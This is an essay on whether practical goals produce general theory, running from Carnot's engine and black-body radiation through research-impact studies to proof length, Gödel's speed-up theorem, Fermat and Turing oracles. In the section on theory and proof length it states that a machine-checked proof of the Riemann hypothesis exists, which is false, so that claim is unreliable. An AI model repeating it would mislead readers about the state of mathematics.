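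Carnot saw that an engine needs a cold body as well as a hot one, and that it gets its work from heat passing between the two. He then imagined an engine that wastes nothing. Gas in a cylinder expands while touching the hot body, then keeps expanding while insulated until it has cooled. It is then compressed while touching the cold body, and compressed further while insulated, which heats it up again. Heat never flows between things at noticeably different temperatures, so the engine can also run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one.

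The argument that no engine can beat Carnot's is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose his engine takes 100 units of heat from a boiler, turns 21 into work and releases 79 into a river. Suppose a rival engine takes the same amount of heat from the same boiler, but turns 25 units into work and releases 75 into the river. Its owner could use 21 of those 25 units to drive Carnot's engine backwards, which would take 79 units out of the river and put 100 back into the boiler. The boiler would be as it was, the river would have lost 4 units of heat, and the owner would have 4 units of work to spare. A ship with both engines could cross the ocean without fuel, by cooling the sea a little. If that is impossible, so is the rival engine. The same reasoning shows that all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, whether they use steam, air or alcohol vapour.

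Carnot himself believed that heat was an indestructible fluid, so in his version of the argument all 100 units reached the river, and a better engine would have made work out of nothing. He was wrong about the fluid, but his conclusion still holds. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025), an analysis of the theory, traces how the German physicist Rudolf Clausius built on it.

Around 1850 Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, combined Carnot's result with the conservation of energy. On Thomson's temperature scale, which starts at absolute zero, the heat that an ideal engine releases (Qc) and the heat that it takes in (Qh) are in the same ratio as the two temperatures:

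Qc / Qh = Tc / Th

The work is the difference between the two amounts of heat, so for any engine

efficiency ≤ 1 − Tc / Th

With a boiler at 373 K, the boiling point of water at ordinary pressure, and a river at 293 K, or 20 °C, the limit is

1 − 293/373 ≈ 0.21

or about 21 per cent. Better bearings and thicker insulation can bring an engine nearer to 21 per cent but never past it. A hotter boiler raises the limit itself. At 453 K, which means steam at about ten times the pressure of the atmosphere, it is 35 per cent.

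Clausius also noticed that in the ideal engine, heat divided by temperature is the same going in as coming out. In the example, 100/373 and 78.6/293 are both about 0.268. In a real engine, this ratio is larger for the heat coming out than for the heat going in. He named this quantity entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics is the claim that the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Engineers later ran Carnot's cycle backwards to make refrigerators, and chemists used entropy to work out which reactions can happen by themselves.

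Carnot's theory did very little to improve the steam engine at first. Asimov Press relates that Carnot printed 600 copies of his book at his own expense and that it went largely unnoticed until the French engineer Émile Clapeyron drew attention to it in 1834. By then the mine engineers of Cornwall had multiplied the work their engines did per bushel of coal by using high-pressure steam and publishing monthly performance figures, so they could copy whoever had the best results. The theory helped engine builders much later, for instance in the 1890s, when Rudolf Diesel set out to design an engine that came as close to Carnot's cycle as he could.

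### The brightness of a lamp

In the second half of the nineteenth century, companies that sold light had no reliable unit for measuring it, because they compared lamps with candles and oil flames, which varied in brightness. Competition between gas and electric lighting made the problem urgent. In 1888 the German association of gas and water specialists asked Hermann von Helmholtz, president of the new Imperial Institute of Physics and Technology in Berlin, to examine the existing standards and find a unit that the whole world could accept. The historian Dieter Hoffmann describes what happened next in a chapter of *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues, 2000).

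Germany already had the Hefner lamp, which burned amyl acetate and was cheap and fairly steady. But its brightness changed with humidity and air pressure, and it only allowed people to compare one light with another. Otto Lummer, who led the work in Berlin, wanted an absolute standard.

The best candidate was a black body, which absorbs all the radiation that falls on it. The Max Planck Society's *Energy in packets* explains that the radiation a hot black body gives off depends only on its temperature, whatever its material. The physicist Gustav Kirchhoff had worked this out in 1859. Carnot found the same sort of independence in engines, and here it would let any laboratory reproduce the standard.

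No perfect black body exists in nature, and sheets of metal covered in soot were poor substitutes. In 1895 Lummer and his colleague Wilhelm Wien proposed using a hollow container with a small hole, kept at an even temperature. Light that enters the hole bounces between the walls until they absorb it, so the hole is blacker than any paint. Three years later Lummer and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had an electrically heated version that reached about 1,500 °C. Their most sensitive detectors used platinum strips about a thousandth of a millimetre thick and could register a temperature change of a ten-millionth of a degree.

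With this equipment the Berlin physicists could test a formula of Wien's for how much energy a black body radiates at each wavelength. In November 1899 Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim reported that the measurements departed from it systematically, while Friedrich Paschen in Hanover found that they agreed well enough. Heinrich Rubens and Kurlbaum settled the matter in the summer of 1900 with much longer waves, of up to about 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). On Sunday 7 October, Rubens and his wife called on the theoretical physicist Max Planck, and Rubens described the results. Planck found a formula that fitted them the same evening and sent it to Rubens on a postcard. In modern notation it reads

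u = (8πhν³/c³) × 1/(e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Here u is the energy per unit of volume and frequency, ν the frequency, T the temperature, c the speed of light, and k and h are constants of nature. Wien's formula is the same without the "− 1", so it gives Planck's value multiplied by 1 − e^(−hν/kT). For a black body at 1,400 °C, Wien's result is too low by less than one part in a million for orange light with a wavelength of 0.6 micrometres. It is 24 per cent too low at 6 micrometres, the longest wavelength in Lummer and Pringsheim's first tests, and 84 per cent too low at 50 micrometres.

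So Wien's formula was almost exactly right for visible light, which is what people buy lamps for. The error that led Planck to a new formula was at wavelengths people can't see.

The work gradually had less to do with the lighting industry. In its annual report for 1895–96, the institute still hoped for a better light standard, but Hoffmann finds that by 1899–1900 the stated aim was to test the fundamental laws of radiation. Planck had a different purpose. Olivier Darrigol, in the same volume as Hoffmann, explains that from 1895 Planck was trying to derive from electrodynamics why processes such as cooling run in only one direction. He wanted the second law to hold without exception, and he approached this through black-body radiation.

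On 14 December 1900 Planck presented a derivation of his formula that required dividing energy into equal portions of size hν. Historians still disagree about whether he believed energy really comes in portions. In his Nobel lecture he credited Albert Einstein with the first breakthrough in applying the idea. The gas trade's request helps explain why Berlin had the best radiation laboratory in the world, but not what Planck did with the results.

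The industry's own question took much longer to answer. Germany kept the Hefner lamp as its standard into the 1940s. In 1948, sixty years after the gas and water specialists had asked, an international conference defined the unit of brightness by a black body at the freezing point of platinum.

### Why different goals can end in the same theory

The second law applies to both draining mines and measuring lamps, though the two problems have little in common. Ludwig Boltzmann had already connected them in 1884, when he showed why the total radiation of a black body rises with the fourth power of its temperature. He imagined a cylinder and piston filled with radiation instead of steam, and took the radiation through Carnot's cycle. He could do this because Carnot's limit holds for any working substance.

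People don't choose the obstacles to their goals, and if an obstacle is a general law, people with quite different goals will run into it. Fritz Haber, who wanted ammonia for fertiliser, had to use thermodynamics to find the temperatures and pressures at which nitrogen and hydrogen would combine in useful amounts.

Some people go further and conclude that almost any worthwhile goal will lead to broad progress if it is hard enough. On this view, a society that sets out to end poverty must either find it easy or make progress on everything else along the way, including cancer and cheap energy, because advances in one field help others. For example, better ways of storing information improve education, which produces more scientists, teachers and programmers, some of whom improve information storage.

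The claim is hard to refute as it stands, because if a country reaches a difficult goal and little happens elsewhere, a defender can always reply that the goal was not difficult enough. The Moon landings seem a reasonable test, since few projects have looked harder in advance. The Apollo programme was a major early customer for integrated circuits and helped to make them cheap and reliable, which eventually benefited every science. But the flight paths relied on Newton's mechanics, and the programme did little for the understanding of cancer. When President Nixon called for a similar effort against cancer in 1971, biologists still had nearly all the work ahead of them. Attempts to make gold, a harder goal than reaching the Moon, gave chemistry much of its equipment but did nothing for people with smallpox.

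Some evidence also suggests that help from other fields doesn't keep pace with the difficulty. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at the usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers needed might have risen even more without better software and materials from other fields, but it should have fallen if every advance made all the others easier to the extent the argument requires.

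The argument is more convincing about resources than about theory. Almost any large, well-funded project trains people and pays for instruments that others can use. But it will lead to a general theory only if a gap in theory is holding it up, and the project's difficulty is weak evidence of such a gap. A tunnel under the sea, for example, can be extremely hard to dig without raising any questions about the laws of nature.

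### Attempts to count

Since the 1960s, several groups have tried to replace stories like these with numbers. The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and wanted to know what it had got for the money. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the final report of its study, covers 20 weapons and pieces of equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each with its predecessor and traced the improvements to 710 documented "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it.

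Of these events, 61 per cent were aimed at the requirements of a specific system. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who had led the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that 91 per cent of the events were technology and 9 per cent science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from research with no practical purpose. Defenders of basic research were alarmed and had grounds to object. The teams ignored everything before 1945, which excluded the theories of Newton and Maxwell, although the engineers relied on them every day. The teams also counted every event equally. A 2019 reassessment in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* calls this the most important criticism, because the few scientific events included the transistor.

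Some of the worries about Hindsight turned out to be minor. When two teams independently studied the same torpedo, the team with the larger sample found about 90 per cent of the events that the other had found. The final report also claims less than its reputation suggests. It states that the project supports no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that research in the United States, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. TRACES, published in 1968, examined the origins of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, ferrites (magnetic materials that early computers used for memory), and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules to study them). According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, the researchers traced events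 as far back as the 1850s and classed about 70 per cent of them as "non-mission" research, which peaked twenty to thirty years before the innovation. For ferrites, the earliest event was work on crystals in 1895.

Much of the gap between 0.3 and 70 per cent probably comes from the choice of starting date. Looking back twenty years from a finished machine turns up mostly engineering work, while going back far enough eventually leads to someone who was simply curious. The two studies also categorized events differently, and one looked mainly at military equipment while the other looked mainly at civilian products. Each study found that the kind of research its sponsor funded was the kind that mattered, which may not be a coincidence.

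Medicine has had a similar dispute. In 1976 the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a study of the ten most important recent advances in treating heart, blood vessel and lung disease. They picked out more than 500 key articles behind these advances and judged that 62 per cent reported basic research and 41 per cent had no clinical aim when the work was done.

Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the original study for the intensive care of newborn babies, and concluded that it was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". Using their own method, based on publication databases, they classed between 2 and 21 per cent of the research behind five advances as basic, compared with 62 per cent in the original. They warned readers not to make too much of their own figures either. The gap is too large to be explained by the change from heart medicine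 to newborn care, and suggests that the result depends heavily on who decides what is basic, and how.

If one accepts Comroe and Dripps's judgements, at least 21 per cent of the articles were basic research with a clinical aim, since 62 per cent were basic and only 41 per cent had no clinical aim. The political scientist Donald Stokes made this overlap the subject of *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). He objected to placing research on a single line from pure to applied, and instead asked two questions: whether the researcher wants fundamental understanding, and whether the researcher has a use in mind. Niels Bohr wanted only understanding when he worked on the structure of the atom, Thomas Edison wanted only practical uses, and Pasteur and Carnot wanted both. Over about ten years, Lummer's laboratory moved from practical work like Edison's towards fundamental research like Bohr's, without changing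 much of its equipment.

Stokes's scheme became popular with research funders. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), a paper on how economists can influence policy, credits it with inspiring the National Science Foundation to judge grant applications partly on their "broader impacts". By 2014 one of the foundation's senior officials felt he had to warn against forcing all basic research into Pasteur's quadrant. The scheme establishes that one project can seek both understanding and practical use, but someone would have to count projects to find out how many do.

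More recent studies cover far more cases. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) linked 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles through their citations, a method that Kellogg Insight explains for general readers. A patent that cites an article is one step from science, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 61 per cent of patents link back to an article, and 80 per cent of articles that have been cited at least once link forward to a patent. The typical distance was two to four steps. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, 2024) used the same measure to estimate how much closeness to science adds to a patent's value.

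However, a chain of four citations is a weak connection. Inventors and their lawyers cite articles for several reasons, including the legal duty to disclose earlier work. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) repeats earlier researchers' warning against treating such citations as clear signs that knowledge passed from the article to the invention. *Discoverability matters* (2026) adds that the number of citations cannot show how deeply an invention depends on the science it cites. A more basic difficulty is that these links run from science to invention, so they would look much the same if nobody had ever developed a theory because of a practical problem.

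### Radio and longitude

Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, thought that useful things mostly come from people who don't care about use. He argued this in "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge" (1939), a title Dijkgraaf later reversed for his own essay. Flexner recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who was the most useful worker in science. Eastman said Marconi, for radio. Flexner replied that Marconi had contributed almost nothing compared with James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, neither of whom had been trying to make anything useful.

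Radio is a strong case for Flexner. In the 1860s Maxwell worked out equations for electricity and magnetism that allow waves to travel through empty space at a speed of

1/√(ε₀μ₀)

where ε₀ and μ₀ are constants that describe the strength of electric and magnetic forces. Two German physicists had already measured the necessary quantity with charged jars and coils of wire, and it gave about 311,000 kilometres a second. The best figure for the speed of light at the time was about 315,000. Maxwell concluded that light is such a wave. Hertz produced much longer waves from electric sparks in the late 1880s, and Marconi began sending messages with them a few years later. People had long wanted to talk to someone beyond the horizon, but that wish would not have told anyone to look for an electromagnetic wave. Even the Hindsight report concedes that no one could have invented radio without Maxwell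 and Hertz.

Flexner's account leaves out some cases in which practical problems led to science. Telegraph companies needed a standard of electrical resistance, partly to find faults in their undersea cables, and Maxwell sat on the committee that produced one and did some of the measuring himself. In 1901 Marconi received a radio signal across the Atlantic, although most physicists expected radio waves to travel straight into space. The next year Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside separately suggested that an electrically conducting layer high in the atmosphere bent the waves back. They were right, and the study of that layer became its own science.

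Longitude is a difficult case for a different reason, because the practical question got a very good answer with hardly any new theory. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a sailor who knows the local time and the time at home can work out how far east or west he has gone. People had understood this since the sixteenth century, but no clock kept good enough time on a rolling ship. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. Half a degree is two minutes of time, which over six weeks allows an error of about three seconds a day.

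John Harrison, a carpenter who taught himself to make clocks, spent most of his life on the problem of finding longitude at sea. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, his fourth timekeeper was wrong by about 39 seconds after nearly seven weeks, which put the ship's calculated position off by about ten nautical miles. Its accuracy came from careful workmanship and from devices such as a strip of brass and steel that bent with temperature to correct the rate.

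The same prize also paid for theory. Astronomers hoped to use the Moon as a clock by measuring its distance from certain stars and looking up the time in a table. They had to predict the Moon's position months ahead, which was difficult because the Sun disturbs its orbit around the Earth. The mathematician Leonhard Euler developed equations for the problem, and the astronomer Tobias Mayer used them to make tables good enough for navigation. In 1765 Parliament awarded £3,000 to Mayer's widow and £300 to Euler. Sailors used the lunar method alongside timekeepers for decades because good timekeepers were expensive.

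Harrison's clock let anyone who could afford one find their position without using the theory of the Moon's motion. Astronomers kept improving the theory long after clocks became cheap because they had other reasons to care about it. Whether people keep working on a theory once an easier method is available may depend on whether they have such reasons.

### The searches that people forget

Unlike Harrison's, most practical searches that ended without a theory are not famous. Around 1810 the French confectioner Nicolas Appert published a way of preserving food by sealing it in jars and boiling the jars. The method worked, but he did not know why, and few people outside the trade remember him. Around 1900 wine growers in Austria and Italy fired thousands of specially built cannon at storm clouds to prevent hail. The cannon did not work, and the growers gave them up within a few years, having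 learned little about clouds.

This kind of forgetting can make practical searches seem much more likely to lead to a theory than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people undertake 1,000 practical searches and 50 of them lead to a theory. Historians of science write about 40 of the 50, because theories interest them, and about 40 of the other 950. Half the searches in their books then lead to a theory, although the true rate is one in twenty.

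The counting studies have this problem too. Hindsight, TRACES and Comroe and Dripps all started with things that worked and examined how much research lay behind them. Finding out how often a practical problem leads to a theory would require starting with the problems, including those that people solved by tinkering and those they abandoned. The Hindsight report acknowledges that its teams did not investigate failures, although it mentions that the Navaho missile, which never entered service, was an especially rich source of useful technology.

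Nobody knows how common the pattern is. It is easy to find among the great theories of the nineteenth century, but it is probably rare among practical searches as a whole, because people solve many problems by trial and error and give up on many more.

A fairer sample would be a list of wishes written in advance. Robert Boyle's list from the 1660s has 24 entries, including flying, transmuting metals, finding longitude reliably, curing wounds at a distance, making glass that bends under a hammer, and making varnish that gives off perfume when rubbed. Transmutation required nuclear physics, and longitude required a good clock. Scented coatings of roughly the kind Boyle wanted have been on sale since the 1960s, but no great theory came of them. The list is short, it reflects the wishes of one unusually curious man, and scholars would disagree about how to classify half of it. But a count based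 on it would give wishes that led to no great theory, such as the varnish, the same weight as wishes such as transmutation.

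## Why a short question can need a long answer, and how little a bare answer says

Nobody could have told Boyle which of his wishes would need a new theory and which only a good craftsman. Mathematicians face a similar uncertainty, but they can state it exactly because their questions and answers consist of symbols, which they can count. Logicians have known since the 1930s that there is no general way to predict the length of an answer from the length of the question.

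### No limit that anyone can compute

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, repeats David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones of the form A and "if A then B". The last statement is the one proved. Checking such a list takes patience but no insight, so a computer can do it.

Peano arithmetic is the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers. It would be convenient if every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most, say, 10ⁿ symbols, because then people would know when to stop looking. But no such rule holds, however generous the limit. More precisely, there is no computable function f such that every provable statement of n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. (A function is computable if a program can work out its value for every n.)

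Suppose a computable function f(n) gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement with n symbols. A program could then take any statement, count its symbols, compute f(n), write out every string of up to f(n) symbols and check whether any of them was a proof. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would end. If none of the strings was a proof, the statement would have no proof. The program could therefore decide what is provable, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that, so no such function exists.

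Turing's reason concerns whether programs halt. Suppose a program H could tell, for any program, whether it will eventually halt. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about that program, so H cannot exist. But a program that decided what is provable could also tell whether any program halts. If a program halts, the record of its run can serve as a proof that it halts, and if it never halts, no such proof exists unless the axioms prove something false.

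For each n, there is a limit to how long the shortest proof of a provable statement of n symbols can be, because there are only finitely many such statements. Nobody can compute this limit in general. Lacerda (2014), in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, bounds it with the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given size can run before it halts. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) describes how to construct a single series of provable formulas whose shortest proofs outgrow every computable function.

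Gödel's methods make it possible to write down an example:

"This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols."

The statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols" is true if Peano arithmetic is consistent. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the statement had a proof that short, Peano arithmetic could also verify by a long calculation that the proof existed, and would then prove both the statement and its negation. The statement does have a long proof, which checks every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirms that none of them proves it.

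### How stronger axioms shorten proofs

The last paragraph is a short proof of the googolplex statement, but it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Adding that assumption as an axiom shortens the proof from more than a googolplex symbols to a few pages.

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that this happens in general. He compared Peano arithmetic with a stronger system that also has axioms about sets of numbers, then with one that adds sets of those sets, and so on. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, states the result. For every computable function f, there is a statement S that both the weaker and the stronger system can prove, but for which

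shortest proof in the weaker system > f(shortest proof in the stronger system)

If f(n) is 10ⁿ, for instance, some statement has a proof of n steps in the stronger system but no proof of 10ⁿ steps or fewer in the weaker one. Gödel measured length in steps and never published a proof of his claim. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved the version that counts symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own claim for ordinary arithmetic. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem.

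Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, gives their argument in a few lines. Let A be a new axiom that the old axioms do not prove, and let S be any statement. Once A is an axiom, "A or S" has a very short proof. Suppose a computable function limited how much longer the old system's proofs could be. A program could then work out the limit for "A or S", search all the old system's proofs up to that length, and find out whether any of them proves it. The old system proves "A or S" exactly when the old axioms together with "not A" prove S. No program can decide this for every S, so no such function exists.

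The argument works for any new axiom that the old ones do not prove, even an uninteresting one. The statements it concerns are also artificial, since nobody needs a proof of "A or S" when S has nothing to do with A. So the theorem alone is weak evidence that a good theory shortens the answers to questions people care about.

In 1987 the American logician George Boolos published a more natural example, which *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) recommends for students. Three axioms define a function f of two numbers. If the first number is 1, f doubles the second, so f(1, 4) is 8. If the first is 2, f raises 2 to the power of the second, so f(2, 4) is 16. For larger first numbers, f grows much faster: f(3, 4) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. Under two more axioms, the number 1 has a certain property, and whenever a number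 has it, so does the next number. Boolos concludes that f(5, 5) has the property.

Most people would accept this inference at once. But without lemmas, a proof in first-order logic has to go from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on, in roughly f(5, 5) steps, far more than anyone could write down in this universe. First-order lemmas would not make the proof manageable, because the lemma needed is about properties in general, and first-order logic can refer to numbers but not to properties in general. Second-order logic can express that lemma, and Boolos's proof in it takes about a page.

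In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave the problem to automated theorem provers. People had to supply some suitable shorthand notations, but the provers then found the lemmas and a short proof by themselves. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, the provers need only one definition, if it is the right one, to finish in milliseconds.

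### Why theory pays, and where the comparison stops

Boolos's example suggests why theory is worth developing. A theory can supply a concept that the original question does not contain, and a proof that uses this concept can cover in a few steps what would otherwise take one step for each case. Similarly, Joukowski's theorem let engineers calculate the lift of wing shapes nobody had tested.

Most mathematical theories add definitions and lemmas rather than axioms, and these can also shorten proofs greatly. If each proof in a chain of 50 lemmas uses the previous lemma twice, the whole chain takes 50 short proofs. Without lemmas, the proof of the first one has to appear 2⁴⁹ times, or about 560 trillion. General lemmas, which cover infinitely many cases, can shorten proofs even more. Pudlak explains that removing all the lemmas from a proof in first-order logic can make its length grow faster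 than any fixed number of repeated exponentials.

But a long proof need not contain any theory. The long proof of the googolplex statement is only a list of failed candidates. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, is a more familiar case. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check well over a thousand configurations, and a simpler proof from the 1990s still needs 633. Most of the length comes from the number of cases, so the proof may not be deep.

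A richer theory doesn't always make proofs shorter. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes work by Patrick Caldon and Aleksandar Ignjatović on systems that prove the same simple statements about numbers. Allowing proof by induction for a wider class of statements shortened some proofs enormously, but then adding certain axioms about sets of numbers hardly shortened proofs any further.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to the theorems mathematicians care about. In 1983 Joel Spencer, quoted in the email-list post *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*, described a common belief that "short interesting theorems have short proofs", and thought mathematicians were only beginning to notice that it might be false. The belief is hard to test because a known proof gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example,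 shrank to less than a hundredth of its original length within days. Pudlak points out that logicians can prove that a statement has no short proof only if the statement is artificial or the system is very weak. His 1998 example of a result far out of reach, a demonstration that the four-colour theorem has no short proof, would still be a good example today.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that there are no positive whole numbers x, y and z for which

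xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

when n is greater than 2. He added that he had found a marvellous proof, but that the margin was too small for it. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, with one part written jointly with Richard Taylor. It takes more than a hundred pages and relies on a great deal of earlier work. A schoolchild can understand the question, although it isn't practical, because nobody wants anything that depends on the answer.

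Books often use the theorem to illustrate how a simple question can force people to create a theory. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris academy that he had a proof. He had split xⁿ + yⁿ into factors with the help of complex numbers, and had assumed that these numbers break down into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. Unfortunately, they sometimes don't. The same failure is easier to see with numbers that involve √−5, where

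6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

and none of the four factors breaks down any further.

The German mathematician Ernst Kummer had already published the failure of unique factorization for Lamé's kind of number in 1844. He then introduced "ideal numbers", extra factors that make factorization unique again. In the example, 2 becomes P × P, 3 becomes Q × R, 1 + √−5 becomes P × Q, and 1 − √−5 becomes P × R. Both ways of writing 6 then have the same four factors, P, P, Q and R. With ideal numbers Kummer proved Fermat's claim for many exponents, including every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. Richard Dedekind later developed them into ideals, which are now a standard part of algebra courses.

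In 1910 Kurt Hensel told a story that Kummer invented ideal numbers because he had made Lamé's mistake himself in an attempt on Fermat's problem. The historian Harold Edwards examined the evidence in the 1970s and found little to support it. He concluded that Kummer was mainly interested in reciprocity laws. Kummer himself called Fermat's claim more a curiosity than a central point of the science.

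Reciprocity laws are a good example of theory that shortens answers. Suppose we want to know whether any square number leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by the prime 1,000,003. Trying squares one by one could mean testing 500,001 of them. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved that for two odd primes, at least one of which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the question has the same answer if the primes swap places. Since 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and 1,000,003 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, we can instead ask whether any square leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Squares leave only 0, 1 or 4, so the answer is no. Kummer wanted similar laws for higher powers, and to find them he needed to know how his complex numbers broke down into factors.

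Fermat's problem was therefore a famous application of Kummer's theory but probably not the main reason he developed it. The problem may have done more to motivate the final proof. Wiles had wanted to solve it since childhood, and he started work in earnest in 1986, when Kenneth Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations. But number theorists already wanted to prove that conjecture for its own sake.

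### One bit from Turing's oracle

Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938, published in 1939) gave the word "oracle" its meaning in computing. He imagined an unspecified means of solving a whole class of mathematical problems, "a kind of oracle as it were", and said of its nature only that it "cannot be a machine". A computer connected to the oracle works normally until it reaches a special state, then submits a question and enters one of two other states, depending on whether the answer is yes or no. Each answer therefore provides only one bit of information.

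Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. *GoldbachGPU* (2026) reports that computers have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved it. An oracle that can tell whether a program will halt is enough to settle the question. First, someone writes this program:

1. Start with n = 4.
2. For each prime p up to n/2, check whether n − p is also prime.
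3. If one of them works, add 2 to n and return to step 2.
4. If none of them works, stop.

The program finds 4 = 2 + 2, then 6 = 3 + 3, then 8 = 3 + 5, and continues until it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes, where it halts. If there is no such number, it runs forever. The person asks the oracle whether the program halts. If the answer is no, Goldbach's conjecture is true.

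In one respect this bit is very valuable, because it replaces a calculation that nobody could ever finish. A Turing machine, the simple kind of computer that Turing defined in 1936, needs only 27 states to run a search like this. If someone knew the longest time that any machine of that size can run before halting, they could in principle settle the conjecture by running the search for that long. But for machines with five states the figure is already 47,176,870 steps, which researchers proved only in 2024, and for six it is too large to write out in ordinary digits.

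The oracle's answer makes it certain that Goldbach's conjecture is true but adds little to our understanding, because it doesn't explain why the conjecture is true or how many ways there are to write a given even number as a sum of two primes. Number theorists already have a crude argument that does better on both. Near a large number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime, so if n is even there should be about n/(2(ln n)²) ways to write it as a sum of two primes. For a million that is about 2,600, and the figure keeps growing, so it would be very surprising if some large even number had none. This gives a reason to expect the conjecture to hold, though it doesn't prove it.

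If the answer were yes, people could find a counterexample by repeated halving, asking whether there is one below 10¹⁰⁰, then below 10⁵⁰, and so on.

They could also ask about a second program Lacerda describes, which goes through all possible proofs from a given set of axioms and halts if it finds a proof of the conjecture. If neither search ever halts, the conjecture is true but those axioms cannot prove it. If the proof search halts, they can ask how long the shortest proof is, then whether a proof of that length begins with a given symbol. With enough one-bit answers, they can recover the whole proof symbol by symbol, though it may be far too long to read.

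The oracle also answers only the question that someone wrote down. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a deliberately faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, where subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0. His version required p + q − n to be 0, which seems equivalent to requiring p + q to equal n. But 3 + 3 − 20 is also 0 in Lean, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upwards. All six of the checking programs he used correctly accepted the proof, because the faulty version is true, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture, which Karazoupis still treated as unproved in December 2026.

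No such oracle can answer every question. An oracle that can tell whether a program halts on a given input cannot tell in general whether a program halts on every input. Turing's own oracle could, because it answers questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that ...?", where a routine calculation can check each pair of x and y. Turing pointed out that Fermat's Last Theorem has this form, and showed that the Riemann hypothesis does too.

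But Turing also proved that his oracle has a limit, using the same kind of argument he had used for ordinary computers. Some machines that consult the oracle print 0s and 1s forever, and these can be put in a numbered list. If a machine with the oracle could tell which machines belong on the list, then another could print, as its nth digit, the opposite of the nth machine's nth digit. This new machine would also print forever, so it would be on the list, say in 12th place. Its 12th digit would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible, so no machine with the oracle can identify the machines on the list. A stronger oracle could, but the same argument would apply to machines that consulted that oracle.

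### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In March 1956, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a more limited machine. It would only have to check whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, rather than a proof of any length. Any computer can do this by trying every string, but with 100 different symbols there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000. Gödel asked how fast the best possible method would be.

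Gödel wrote that if the number of steps grew only in proportion to n, or to n² (a million for a proof of 1,000 symbols), the consequences would be "of the greatest importance". A machine could then completely replace "the mental work of a mathematician concerning Yes-or-No questions". If it found nothing for a large enough n, there would be no point in thinking about the problem any longer. Gödel thought such a method was quite possible, and pointed out that the law of reciprocity gives a saving of this size for questions about squares and remainders, like the one about 1,000,003.

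In a footnote, Gödel made an exception for setting up the axioms. His 1936 theorem makes this a large exception, because a statement with no proof within a billion symbols from one set of axioms may have a one-page proof from another. Whether the machine's failure to find a proof is significant therefore depends partly on the choice of axioms, which the machine does not make. Gödel also limited his claim to yes-or-no questions, so it does not cover deciding what to ask.

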